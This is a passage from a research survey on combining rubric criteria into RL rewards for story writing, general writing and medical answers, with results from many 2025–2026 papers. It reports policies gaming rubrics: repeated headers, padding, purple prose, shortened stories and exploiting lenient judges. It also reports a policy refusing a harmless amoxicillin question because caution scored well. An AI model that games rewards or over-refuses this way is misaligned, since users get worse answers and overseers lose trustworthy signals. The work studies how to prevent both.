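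GEAR nearly eliminated credit for criteria whose prerequisites had failed, but it also removed credit that answers deserved. When both a criterion and its prerequisite held according to the judge's scores, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, and hard gating kept 19%. On cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%.

Lv and colleagues tested a simpler fix, in which they wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it and kept the ordinary sum. Averaged over both policies, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

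These results do not show whether GEAR prevents the loss of appropriateness seen with the sum, because the benchmarks score answers against the same general kind of rubric used in training. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric. Criteria that the graph does not connect can also still offset each other, as when a good reminder to drink water makes up for a missed referral.

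*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a rule that protects the most important criteria when scoring answers to questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted sum, so additional criteria count only for answers that pass this test. For fiction, a developer could use such a rule to require basic coherence while still letting more originality make up for less humour, or the reverse. The method improved results on average, but it also included several other changes, and the paper does not test this rule alone.

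### Why writing improved

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measures appropriateness outside medicine, using four general criteria on 200 prompts in each domain. An answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. These are the average changes over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model:

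| Domain | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science and dialogue, the largest losses were on the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material. Some readers might accept that loss for a more complete answer. Two judges compared whole science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the answer from the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answer.

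The improvement in writing is harder to explain. Merely naming an item from the checklist hardly worked in writing, where it raised the sum by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.3 in medicine. But it didn't work in science either, and science still got worse. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the sum by 18.9 points in writing, almost as much as in medicine, and made answers fail the criterion against unhelpful or repeated material more often than in any other domain. On this evidence, one would expect writing to get worse too.

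The researchers considered whether writing models work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end. When they compared the two placements at similar lengths, they found no clear difference in the reward, and they left the question open. Another possible explanation is that the untrained model scored lowest in writing, so it had the most room to improve. It is also possible that the habit of writing more does less harm here because many writing prompts call for a long text.

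The aggregation method still affected the writing score. In one run for each reward, the score was 58.4 with the sum, 59.9 with the grouped criteria, 64.1 with ProRubric and 66.0 with the whole checklist scored at once. Grouping alone had no clear effect. Nearly half of the prompts came from a creative-writing test and the rest from WritingBench, which covers writing more generally. None of the four criteria concerns character, pacing or plot, so any of these could have got worse while the score rose.

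An overall score can also stop being useful during a long training run on fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on short stories with a single score for a fixed rubric. The reward kept rising almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained one levelled off at roughly 55% to 65%. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

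## Training on aspect scores for stories

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) had a judge score 16 qualities of each story and trained a model on the total, whereas Motwani and colleagues gave each story a single score. *POLARIS* is one of the few experiments on fiction to report scores for coherence, plot and character before and after training. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and 1,388 short stories from published anthologies. For each story, a language model wrote a prompt that could have produced it. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics cards and cost just under $500, including the judge.

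### Six strengths and ten faults

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores six positive aspects and ten faults, each up to a fixed maximum:

| Positive aspect | Maximum | Fault | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fulfilment | 15 | Breaking the prompt's requirements | 15 |
| Arc, pacing and ending | 20 | Incoherence and confused point of view | 20 |
| Character depth and agency | 15 | Generic language | 15 |
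| Voice and style | 15 | Summary in place of scenes | 15 |
| Setting, scenes and sensory detail | 20 | Over-explanation and repetition | 15 |
| Theme, emotion and subtext | 15 | Drift and padding | 20 |
| | | Weak dialogue | 15 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |
| | | Overwrought language | 20 |

The total is the positive scores minus the faults. The judge can also add up to 8 points for a merit, or subtract up to 8 for a failure, that no other item covers, so totals run from −159 to 108. The judge must tie the merit or failure to a specific moment in the story. The extra merit doesn't count if the faults add up to more than half of the positive scores.

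Under the rubric, the judge must also put each flaw in the fault category that fits it best, so that one flaw isn't penalised twice, and support its scores with short quotations. But the judge returns all the scores in one reply, so its assessment of one quality may affect its scores for the others.

High scores for some qualities can still offset low scores for others in the total. A story that loses 12 more points for incoherence can make them up by gaining 6 more for voice and 6 more for sensory detail.

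### Purple prose and short stories

Rajendhran and colleagues changed the reward after finding two problems with it. One was that an earlier version of the rubric had no penalty for purple prose (ornate writing that strains for effect), and models trained to raise the positive scores systematically produced it. This would be expected, since voice and sensory detail can together earn 35 points and vivid language can raise both scores. The researchers give no scores for those early runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

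They added overwrought language as a tenth fault, with the same maximum as incoherence. It covers forced metaphors and sentences that sound literary but mean nothing. It also applies when every metaphor works but there are so many that the story becomes tiring to read.

The other problem was that short stories got inflated scores. A short story contains fewer sentences in which the judge can find faults, so a policy can avoid penalties by writing less. The final reward therefore depends on length as well:

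reward = [g × S/108 − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error − blank] × max(0.15, √(n/t))

S is the judge's total, n is the number of words in the story and t is the target. A program computes the three penalties without the judge. The repetition penalty depends on how often the story repeats lines and short sequences of words. The length error is zero from roughly 15% below the target to 25% above it, and grows outside that range. The blank penalty applies to empty or nearly empty outputs. The gate g is normally 1, but it falls as repetition increases and drops to zero if the output is blank or its length is very far from the target.

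Suppose a prompt asks for 2,000 words, and the judge gives a score of 52 to each of two stories without repetition. The story with 2,000 words gets a reward of 0.48. The other has 1,000 words, so its length error is 0.39 and its reward is 0.12. To match the longer story's reward, the shorter one would need a judge score close to the maximum of 108.

The multiplier helps only when the amount in brackets is positive. If it is negative, multiplying by a number below 1 brings it closer to zero, so a very bad story gets a less negative reward if it is short. The separate length penalty works against this. Rajendhran and colleagues kept that penalty moderate because training often became unstable when it dominated the reward.

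The trained model's stories averaged 99% of the requested length when prompts asked for 1,000 to 4,000 words, the range used in training. When prompts asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the average fell from 88% before training to 72% after.

### A human story in every group

Rajendhran and colleagues add the original human-written anthology story to each group of five stories from the policy, to give GRPO something better to reinforce than the policy's own work. The judge scores all six stories in the same way, but the mean and standard deviation come from the policy's five alone. The human story's advantage is multiplied by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps.

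If the five stories have a mean reward of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the human story, with a reward of 0.65, is four standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the full factor of 0.4 gives it an advantage of 1.6, so training makes its words more probable.

The human stories account for little of the overall improvement. On 180 new prompts, the untrained model averaged 18.5 on the rubric. Ordinary GRPO, in which each group contained six stories written by the policy, raised the average to 49.7, and adding human stories raised it to 52.1. The difference was larger for the longest stories, where ordinary GRPO averaged 37.7 and the version with human stories averaged 44.1. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, so the overall gap of 2.4 points could be due to chance.

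### How the scores changed

GPT-5.4, which did not supply the training reward, graded these results. It gave the human stories for the same prompts an average of 68.7 and its own stories 72.4. Training raised the model's total positive score from 63.4 to 78.1 and lowered its fault score from 45.0 to 26.1, so the drop in faults accounts for more than half of the improvement. Drift and padding fell from 7.3 to 2.8 and generic language from 4.3 to 0.4, but over-explanation fell only from 7.3 to 6.0.

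GPT-5.4 also graded the stories with EQ-Bench Longform, a different rubric with 12 qualities scored from 0 to 20. These are some of the average scores:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | GPT-5.4's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 7.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Compelling plot | 9.8 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Nuanced characters | 9.4 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| Weak dialogue (lower is better) | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Telling instead of showing (lower is better) | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
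| Purple prose (lower is better) | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor (lower is better) | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

All 12 qualities improved on average, so by this judge's scores the model did not improve character or plot at the expense of coherence. But purple prose and forced metaphor hardly changed. Both were already severe in the untrained model, and Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that they may come from the base model's style. The penalty seems to have kept the prose from becoming more ornate during training, but not to have made it much plainer.

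Some of the gain in coherence may come from shorter stories, which are easier to keep consistent. For the longest prompts, the incoherence penalty fell from 22.4 to 11.2 while the stories became shorter. The paper does not explain why the first figure is above the rubric's maximum of 20. For prompts in the training range, the penalty fell from 13.0 to 8.5 with stories very close to the requested length, so length cannot explain the whole improvement.

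### A weighting that favours flat prose

The usual formula for combining the 12 EQ-Bench scores shows how much the choice of weights matters. Rajendhran and colleagues had also trained a version of the model only to imitate the anthology stories. Its stories averaged more than twice the requested length and scored only 15.4 out of 120 on the six positive qualities. But it used hardly any metaphors, so it scored 1.4 for forced poetry, where lower is better.

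The formula turns a forced-poetry score of r into a credit of

20 × ((20 − r) / 20)^1.7

and gives this credit five times the weight of any other quality. For the failed model, the weighted credit is about 88 points out of a possible 100, which makes up about two thirds of its total over all 12 qualities. The model trained with the rubric gets about 6. The final scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Usual weights | Equal weights |
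|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 42.6 |
| Trained to imitate | 41.9 | 26.0 |
| Trained with the rubric | 45.7 | 59.8 |

With the usual weights, the failed model scores higher than the untrained one and within 4 points of the best. Rajendhran and colleagues used equal weights for their evaluation. If the usual formula were the training reward, the untrained model could gain about 27 points just by using as few forced metaphors as the failed model.

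### What the annotators found

Two people with experience in copyediting or freelance writing rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written each one. The texts were answers to 20 prompts by the untrained model, the trained model and Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large. In 40 comparisons of overall ratings with the untrained model, the trained model won 23, tied 8 and lost 9. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a margin of error from 55% to 80%. Against the larger model, its win rate was 51.2%, effectively a tie.

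These ratings are only partly about fiction. Twelve of the 20 prompts came from LongBench-Write, a general test of long writing whose tasks include a wedding speech and the background section of a paper on supermarket software. The annotators' scores also differed by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

The annotators' comments describe two recurring problems in the trained model's writing: heavy or jargon-filled language, and contradictory details or confusing transitions. The annotators tended to rate the larger model higher for coherence and prose, and the trained model higher for voice, depth and fulfilling the prompt. Because these ratings compare two different models, they do not show that training improved style at the expense of coherence, or that it made either problem worse. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that coherence improved with training.

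The automatic scores can also miss problems that readers notice. The trained model wrote a ghost story that was supposed to have clear internal logic, and the benchmark's judge gave it 5 out of 5 for coherence. The annotators gave it 3 and 2, and one of them found it too inconsistent to become immersed in.

### When good writing makes up for a broken instruction

Many writing prompts come with requirements that are easy to check, such as a word limit or a fixed opening sentence. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, measured how training on writing quality affects a model's ability to follow such instructions. They worked at Tencent with prompts for many kinds of writing, from fiction to advertising. One reward model gave each text a single quality score, and a second model checked whether the text met every requirement. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were:

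| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Complex instructions (ComplexBench) | Simple instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and training on requirements alone made its writing worse. The quality-only model also wrote longer and longer texts, which makes word limits harder to meet. (The paper's text gives this model's writing quality as 6.35 instead of 7.05, but 6.35 would still be an improvement.)

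With a plain average, a beautifully written text that breaks a requirement can still beat a dull one that meets them all. RLMR prevents this by subtracting a penalty δ from every text that breaks a requirement. The penalty is just large enough to put each of those texts at least γ points below the new group mean:

δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a requirement, r_max is the highest quality score among those k texts, and Σr is the sum of all the quality scores. Take four stories with quality scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and suppose that the best one exceeds the word limit. With γ = 1, the penalty is (36 + 4 − 24) / 3, or 5.33:

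| Story | Quality | Within the limit | Adjusted reward | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | No | 3.67 | +1.34 | −0.65 |
| B | 7 | Yes | 7 | +0.45 | +1.53 |
| C | 5 | Yes | 5 | −0.45 | +0.22 |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | −1.34 | −1.09 |

Story A's advantage stays negative however good the story is. Story C now gets a positive advantage, although its quality is below average. If every text in a group breaks a requirement, no penalty can separate them, so Liao and colleagues discard the group and try another prompt. They also discard groups in which all the quality scores are very high or very low. Without this filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 for writing quality, only slightly higher than training on the plain average of the two rewards, so the filtering may account for much of RLMR's lead.

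This approach suits requirements that a text either meets or breaks. It does not prevent a model from improving one of coherence, pacing and character while making another worse, because the quality score still combines all three in one number.

### Creativity against faithfulness

A similar conflict appears when a model has to write creatively in some tasks and stay close to a source in others. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained Qwen3-4B at Huawei with one reward for writing quality and another for avoiding hallucinations, which here means statements that the source text does not support. In the version they propose, the writing reward counts only if the reward model finds no hallucination:

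| Reward | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.34% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Against hallucinations only | 0.72% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing quality only | 24.31% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| Writing reward only without hallucinations | 1.08% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

The last two columns are scores on Arena-Hard, where higher is better. Training against hallucinations alone cut the creative-writing score by more than 40%, and training on writing quality alone more than tripled the share of summaries with hallucinations.

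The rewards may not be the only cause, because the training tasks differed too. The model trained against hallucinations was given only summaries and factual questions, while the one trained on writing quality was given only creative prompts. The loss of creative ability could therefore be partly due to the lack of creative prompts in training. The same reward model was used to supply the training signal and to count the hallucinations. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

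The conditional reward did not improve creative writing compared with the plain average, and the results depended on the order of the tasks. The version in the table began with mostly creative prompts and moved gradually towards factual ones. With the same conditional reward but a constant mixture of tasks, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations and the creative-writing score was 23.65%, both slightly worse than with the plain average. Reversing the order raised the creative-writing score to 34.30% and the share of summaries with hallucinations to 9.64%.

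Most fiction has no source to be faithful to, so a rule against unsupported statements would penalise invention. A similar rule could still be useful for a chapter that has to agree with earlier ones. The chapter might lose its reward for style if it contradicted them.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Developers can also multiply scores instead of adding them, which should discourage a policy from neglecting one of them completely. But the policy can still trade one score for another, as Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found in *Creative Priming* with Qwen3-8B on open-ended prompts that included stories.

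In one of their baseline methods, each response's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity, meaning how much it differs from the other responses in its group. A second version also rewards deviation, which is how far a response departs from what the untrained model usually writes. They generated 64 responses to each of 100 test prompts, and a judge scored their quality:

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Distinct responses that are good and unusual |
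|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90.5 | 12.3 | – |
| Quality × diversity | 87.5 | 26.0 | 6.0 |
| The same, with a reward for deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| Creative priming, with a reward for deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

With the reward for deviation, the baseline became almost three times as diverse as the untrained model but lost 13 points of quality. When Albalak and colleagues increased the number of responses per group from 8 to 64, quality fell further, to 69.1. The baseline also tended to write very short answers, such as a single line when asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices.

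The way the reward measures quality may explain part of the loss. It converts the reward model's score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula σ(s + 5), so a score of 0 becomes 0.993 and a score of −2 becomes 0.953. Because the reward multiplies quality by diversity, an increase in diversity of about 4% makes up for this drop. Quality falls steeply only when the score approaches −5, so the reward penalizes very bad responses heavily but does little to stop good responses from getting somewhat worse.

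Creative priming uses one model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each prompt, and another to write the responses. Only the model that writes the primers is trained. In the time-traveller example, the primer suggested focusing on one object that should not exist in that era, and the response described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks. The primer's reward is the product of six scores, which cover the quality and variety of both the responses and the primers.

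Quality still fell from 90.5 to 85.7, but creative priming produced three times as many distinct responses that were both good and unusual as the baseline with the same added reward. It also worked with four commercial models it had not been trained with, making their responses 2.5 to 4.6 times as diverse while maintaining or slightly improving quality. The main drawback is that the system has to generate two texts for each response.

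The diversity score describes a set of responses, and the judge's quality score combines coherence, clarity and several other criteria. Neither measures the separate qualities of a single story, so a story could become more original and less coherent without readers being able to tell from either score.

### Criteria written for each prompt

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary sum but put more work into the rubric. For each writing prompt, a language model proposes 15 to 20 aspects, merges overlapping ones to leave five to eight, and describes several levels of performance for each. The reward is the sum of the aspect scores divided by the maximum possible total.

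Merging the aspects reduces the risk that one quality is counted twice under different names. But the number of levels also affects each aspect's weight in the sum. Each aspect has five to eight levels, and each level covers two points. If scores start at 1, an aspect with eight levels has a maximum of 16 and one with five levels has a maximum of 10. The aspect with eight levels then counts 1.6 times as much, even if it is no more important to the story.

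The model being trained also sees the rubric before it writes. For new prompts, a small separate model supplies the rubric, so the user only has to write the request.

Qwen3-4B's overall WritingBench score rose from 0.681 to 0.863, and its score for literature and art rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Four experts who rated the texts independently preferred the trained model's writing, with average scores of 0.708 against 0.546. Most of the overall WritingBench gain came before reinforcement learning, from training the model to imitate the best of five example responses, chosen with the rubric. That step raised the score to 0.816.

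Scores on some tasks fell while the average rose. On HelloBench, another writing test, the overall score of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.641 to 0.700, but its score for summaries fell from 0.736 to 0.685. In a comparison run that used rubrics written in a single step, reinforcement learning raised the overall WritingBench score by 0.047 but lowered the score for academic and engineering texts from 0.78 to 0.74. Both declines are in scores for particular kinds of text, which do not show whether a story's characters or pacing got worse.

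### Coherence, pacing and character

The clearest trade-offs in these experiments are between broad goals, such as writing well and following instructions. There is much less evidence of trade-offs between qualities within a story, such as coherence, pacing and character. Rajendhran and colleagues report separate scores for coherence, plot and character, and all three rose. The RLCS experiments measured which stories people preferred overall, and the criteria in the ProRubric writing test did not cover character, pacing or plot.

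The StoryRMB results show that judges are unreliable on stories, and their overall impression of a story may affect every score, so a trade of one quality for another could have gone unnoticed. The early purple prose is a reason for caution, because the rubric had no score for it at the time and Rajendhran and colleagues had to find it by reading the stories.

A more direct test would remove one reward at a time, as Wu and colleagues did for factual questions. Researchers could train the same model with and without the character score, then have readers rate the coherence and pacing of both sets of stories. None of the fiction experiments described here includes this comparison.

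## Changing the criteria or the target during training

Most of the rewards described so far stay the same throughout training. If a policy finds an easy way to meet a criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, it can get the same reward for it at every step. Some researchers therefore hide part of the rubric at random, train on one aspect at a time, or rewrite the criteria as the policy changes. Most of their experiments concern medical and scientific questions, and of these methods, only AMARIS has separate results for creative writing.

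### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tested random omission, which they call Rubric Dropout, on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, using medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to held-out test questions. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it would have been too expensive to supply the reward.

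When the largest model trained on the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for its medical answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then the model was filling its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

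At each training step, Rubric Dropout leaves out a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted share from the rest. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls and a developer can still track the full score.

All the answers in a GRPO group have to be scored on the same selection of criteria. Suppose a story rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two stories both meet the first three and fail the rest. Any shared selection would give them equal rewards. But if one story were scored on only the first three criteria and the other on only the last three, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and GRPO would treat two equally good stories as the best and worst possible.

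Averaged over many selections, dropout shrinks every story's lead over its group by the same factor, but a lead that comes from one criterion varies more between selections than an equal lead spread over several. Suppose one story leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both stories lead by 2 points on average. But the first story's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second story's lead has a standard deviation of only 1. The training signal in favour of the story that relies on one criterion is therefore less steady. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

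The same calculation shows that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the average rate at which one criterion makes up for another the same as in the full sum. Dropout also cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

Randomly dropping criteria during training is less effective when some criteria are near-duplicates. One science rubric, for a question about rolling a die, rewards a logical step-by-step order and separately rewards at least four numbered sections in that order. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one still rewards the same layout. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which removes both criteria 50% of the time.

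### How much decline remains

These are the stronger judge's average scores from step 400 to step 600, in percent, when Yang and colleagues dropped criteria individually:

| Model size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
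| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest model's gains reached 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. They came mostly from a slower decline, since peak scores were similar with and without dropout. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak with the full rubric was 67.5%, about 10 points above the best late score in the table. A developer who could occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would have gained more by stopping near the peak than by adding dropout and continuing to train.

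The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than the full rubric. Dropping similar criteria together scored higher than dropping them individually in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point difference comes from this medical setting and uses the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, dropping similar criteria together scored 1.1 points lower.

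The gains also differ between aspects. At step 600, the stronger judge passed these percentages of the medical criteria:

| Aspect | 8 billion: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 4 billion: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical content | 50.2 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Awareness of context | 31.3 | 33.8 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| Communication | 35.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 36.9 |

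Clinical content here includes awareness of context. For the larger model, dropping half of the criteria raised awareness of context by almost 13 points and hardly changed communication. For the smaller model, dropping 30% left awareness of context 7.3 points lower than training on the full rubric, and communication 3.3 points higher. Random omission, like a fixed sum, can therefore coincide with a loss in one aspect and a gain in another. With one run per column and a single checkpoint, chance could explain either result.

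The share of criteria dropped also matters. In medicine, the largest model scored higher at every drop rate from 20% to 50% than with the full rubric, but at 60% its score late in training was half a point lower. Yang and colleagues had expected this kind of failure, because too small a selection of criteria no longer covers everything that makes an answer good.

### Giving more weight to criteria on which answers differ

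POW3R, a 2026 method by Tyagi and colleagues, raises the weight of a criterion when the answers in a group get different verdicts on it. This concentrates the reward, whereas dropout spreads it out. If 8 of 16 answers meet a criterion, the variance of the verdicts is 0.25, compared with about 0.06 if only one does. The even split gives GRPO more information about which answers to reinforce, so POW3R weights that criterion more heavily.

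GRPO already gives more influence to scores that vary widely within a group, and POW3R strengthens this effect. In a story rubric, POW3R could give more weight to a detail that half the stories include than to a convincing ending that only one story has.

When Yang and colleagues trained their largest medical model with POW3R, its score late in training was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the fixed rubric and 30.1% with half of the criteria dropped. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly credited slightly more criteria with POW3R. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is currently learning to game. These results are weak evidence against POW3R, because the difference from the fixed rubric is smaller than the difference between their two repeated runs. They also tested a modified version of POW3R. RubricHub does not sort its criteria into categories,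 so they could not balance weights within each category, and they did not smooth the weights over time.

### Training on one aspect at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reward one aspect at a time instead of adding the aspects together. They sort the criteria of HealthBench into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met in one of these aspects, and the aspect changes with each stage of training, which is one pass through the data.

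They trained on 4,000 conversations and tested on the other 1,000, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Averaged over five runs, the scores were:

| Policy | Weighted sum | One aspect at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took only 41% to 53% as long, because the judge had fewer criteria to read.

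Lan and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about variance. Let Rₘ be the reward for aspect m and βₘ its share of the total weight, so that the usual reward is R = Σ βₘRₘ. If every aspect has the same variance σ², and no two aspects have a correlation as high as ρ, which is below 1, then

Var(R) < σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ βₘ²] < σ²

With five equally weighted aspects and a ρ of 0.4, the term in square brackets is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The total then has at most 52% of the variance of a single aspect, and at most 72% of its standard deviation. An answer that scores high on one aspect often scores near the middle on another, so the totals lie closer together than the separate scores.

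The paper's measurements agree with the theorem. When Qwen3-4B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the average variance among answers to the same prompt was 0.10 for the total and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate aspects. But the theorem depends on the aspects having equal variances. If two uncorrelated aspects have variances of 1 and 0.04, their average has a variance of 0.26, far more than that of the steadier aspect.

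Lan and colleagues argue that a narrower spread of rewards gives the policy a weaker signal, but narrowing alone cannot explain the gain. The GRPO formula in their paper divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so moving every reward closer to the group mean by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged.

Alternation does change how the answers rank. An accurate but incomplete answer may rank below average in its group on the total but at the top when only accuracy counts. Alternation also gives every aspect in the cycle its own stages, however small its weight in the sum, so it changes the balance between aspects, as standardising each aspect does. Lan and colleagues report no experiment that separates the effect of this new balance from that of alternation itself.

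The order of the aspects matters as well. In a further experiment, Lan and colleagues searched for the best aspect to use next. Before every stage, they trained a trial copy of the policy on each of the five aspects with part of the data and picked the aspect whose copy scored best. With 30% of the data in each trial, Qwen3-4B reached 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five randomly chosen fixed orders. The search used every aspect three times in 15 stages, so only the order differed. This gain is larger than the original advantage over the sum, but the five trials before each stage take one and a half times as much computing as the stage itself. Part of the gain could also be luck in the selection if the search used the test conversations to choose between copies.

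During a stage on completeness, accuracy has a weight of zero, so the policy can become less accurate without losing reward. The method relies on later stages to restore what earlier ones damaged. Lan and colleagues report only overall scores, which do not show how much each aspect declines while training targets the others. For stories, character could likewise get worse during a long stage on pacing.

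Lan and colleagues also tested the policy with the same judge and the same kind of rubric that they used for the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such a score can rise while judges who do not see the rubric prefer the untrained model. In another experiment by Lan and colleagues, training on one aspect at a time did not remove the problem of a lenient judge. When Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge, it gave the policy trained this way a score of 0.84, while Qwen3-32B gave it 0.66. The policy trained on the weighted sum received 0.85 from Qwen3-4B and 0.63 from Qwen3-32B.

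### Rewriting the rubric as the policy learns

Alternation changes which criteria count but not how they are worded, so a flaw in the rubric remains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between the current policy's answers and reference answers. For example, if the policy's stories began to explain their theme in the last paragraph and the reference stories did not, such a comparison could lead to a criterion against explaining the theme there.

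*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that updates of this kind rely too much on the current answers and keep no record of which earlier changes failed. In its system, a language model reads each answer and reports shortcuts, flaws in the rubric and skills to train next. Another model summarises the reports, searches a database of earlier reports and edits, and revises the rubric. If the policy has found a new shortcut, the system edits the rubric to guard against it. If the policy meets the current criteria easily, the system raises the standard. Otherwise, it mostly leaves the rubric alone.

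One edit shows why the record is useful. The policy had refused to say whether a patient who missed a dose of amoxicillin should double the next one, although the standard advice is not to. The refusal scored well because the rubric gave points for cautious language and for referring the patient to a doctor. The database showed that an earlier, broad penalty for refusing had made the policy too direct about risky doses. Instead of repeating it, the system lowered the points for generic caution, added a reward for giving standard advice with warning signs, and penalised only unexplained refusals of harmless questions.

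Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for up to 400 steps. They tested whether the gain came from changing the rubric during training or simply from ending up with a better one:

| Rubric | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 57.1 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Revised without a record | 57.4 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 39.1 |
| AMARIS's final version, used from the start | 59.9 | 41.7 | 35.5 | 40.9 |
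| Revised by AMARIS throughout | 60.3 | 41.8 | 35.5 | 41.2 |

Using the final rubric from the start recovered most of the gain, including 2.8 of the 3.2 points on WritingBench. The remaining 0.4 points are less than the variation Wu and colleagues found when they repeated that evaluation on a single trained model. In these experiments, nearly all of the benefit came from having better criteria rather than from changing them during training.

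AMARIS still needed a full training run to produce the final rubric. The analysis used about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. It added about 5% to the training time when it ran in the background and 92% when training paused for each update.

Some edits also undid earlier ones. Over three runs in science, medicine and instruction following, the system reversed a change within eight steps 118 times without the record and 75 times with it.

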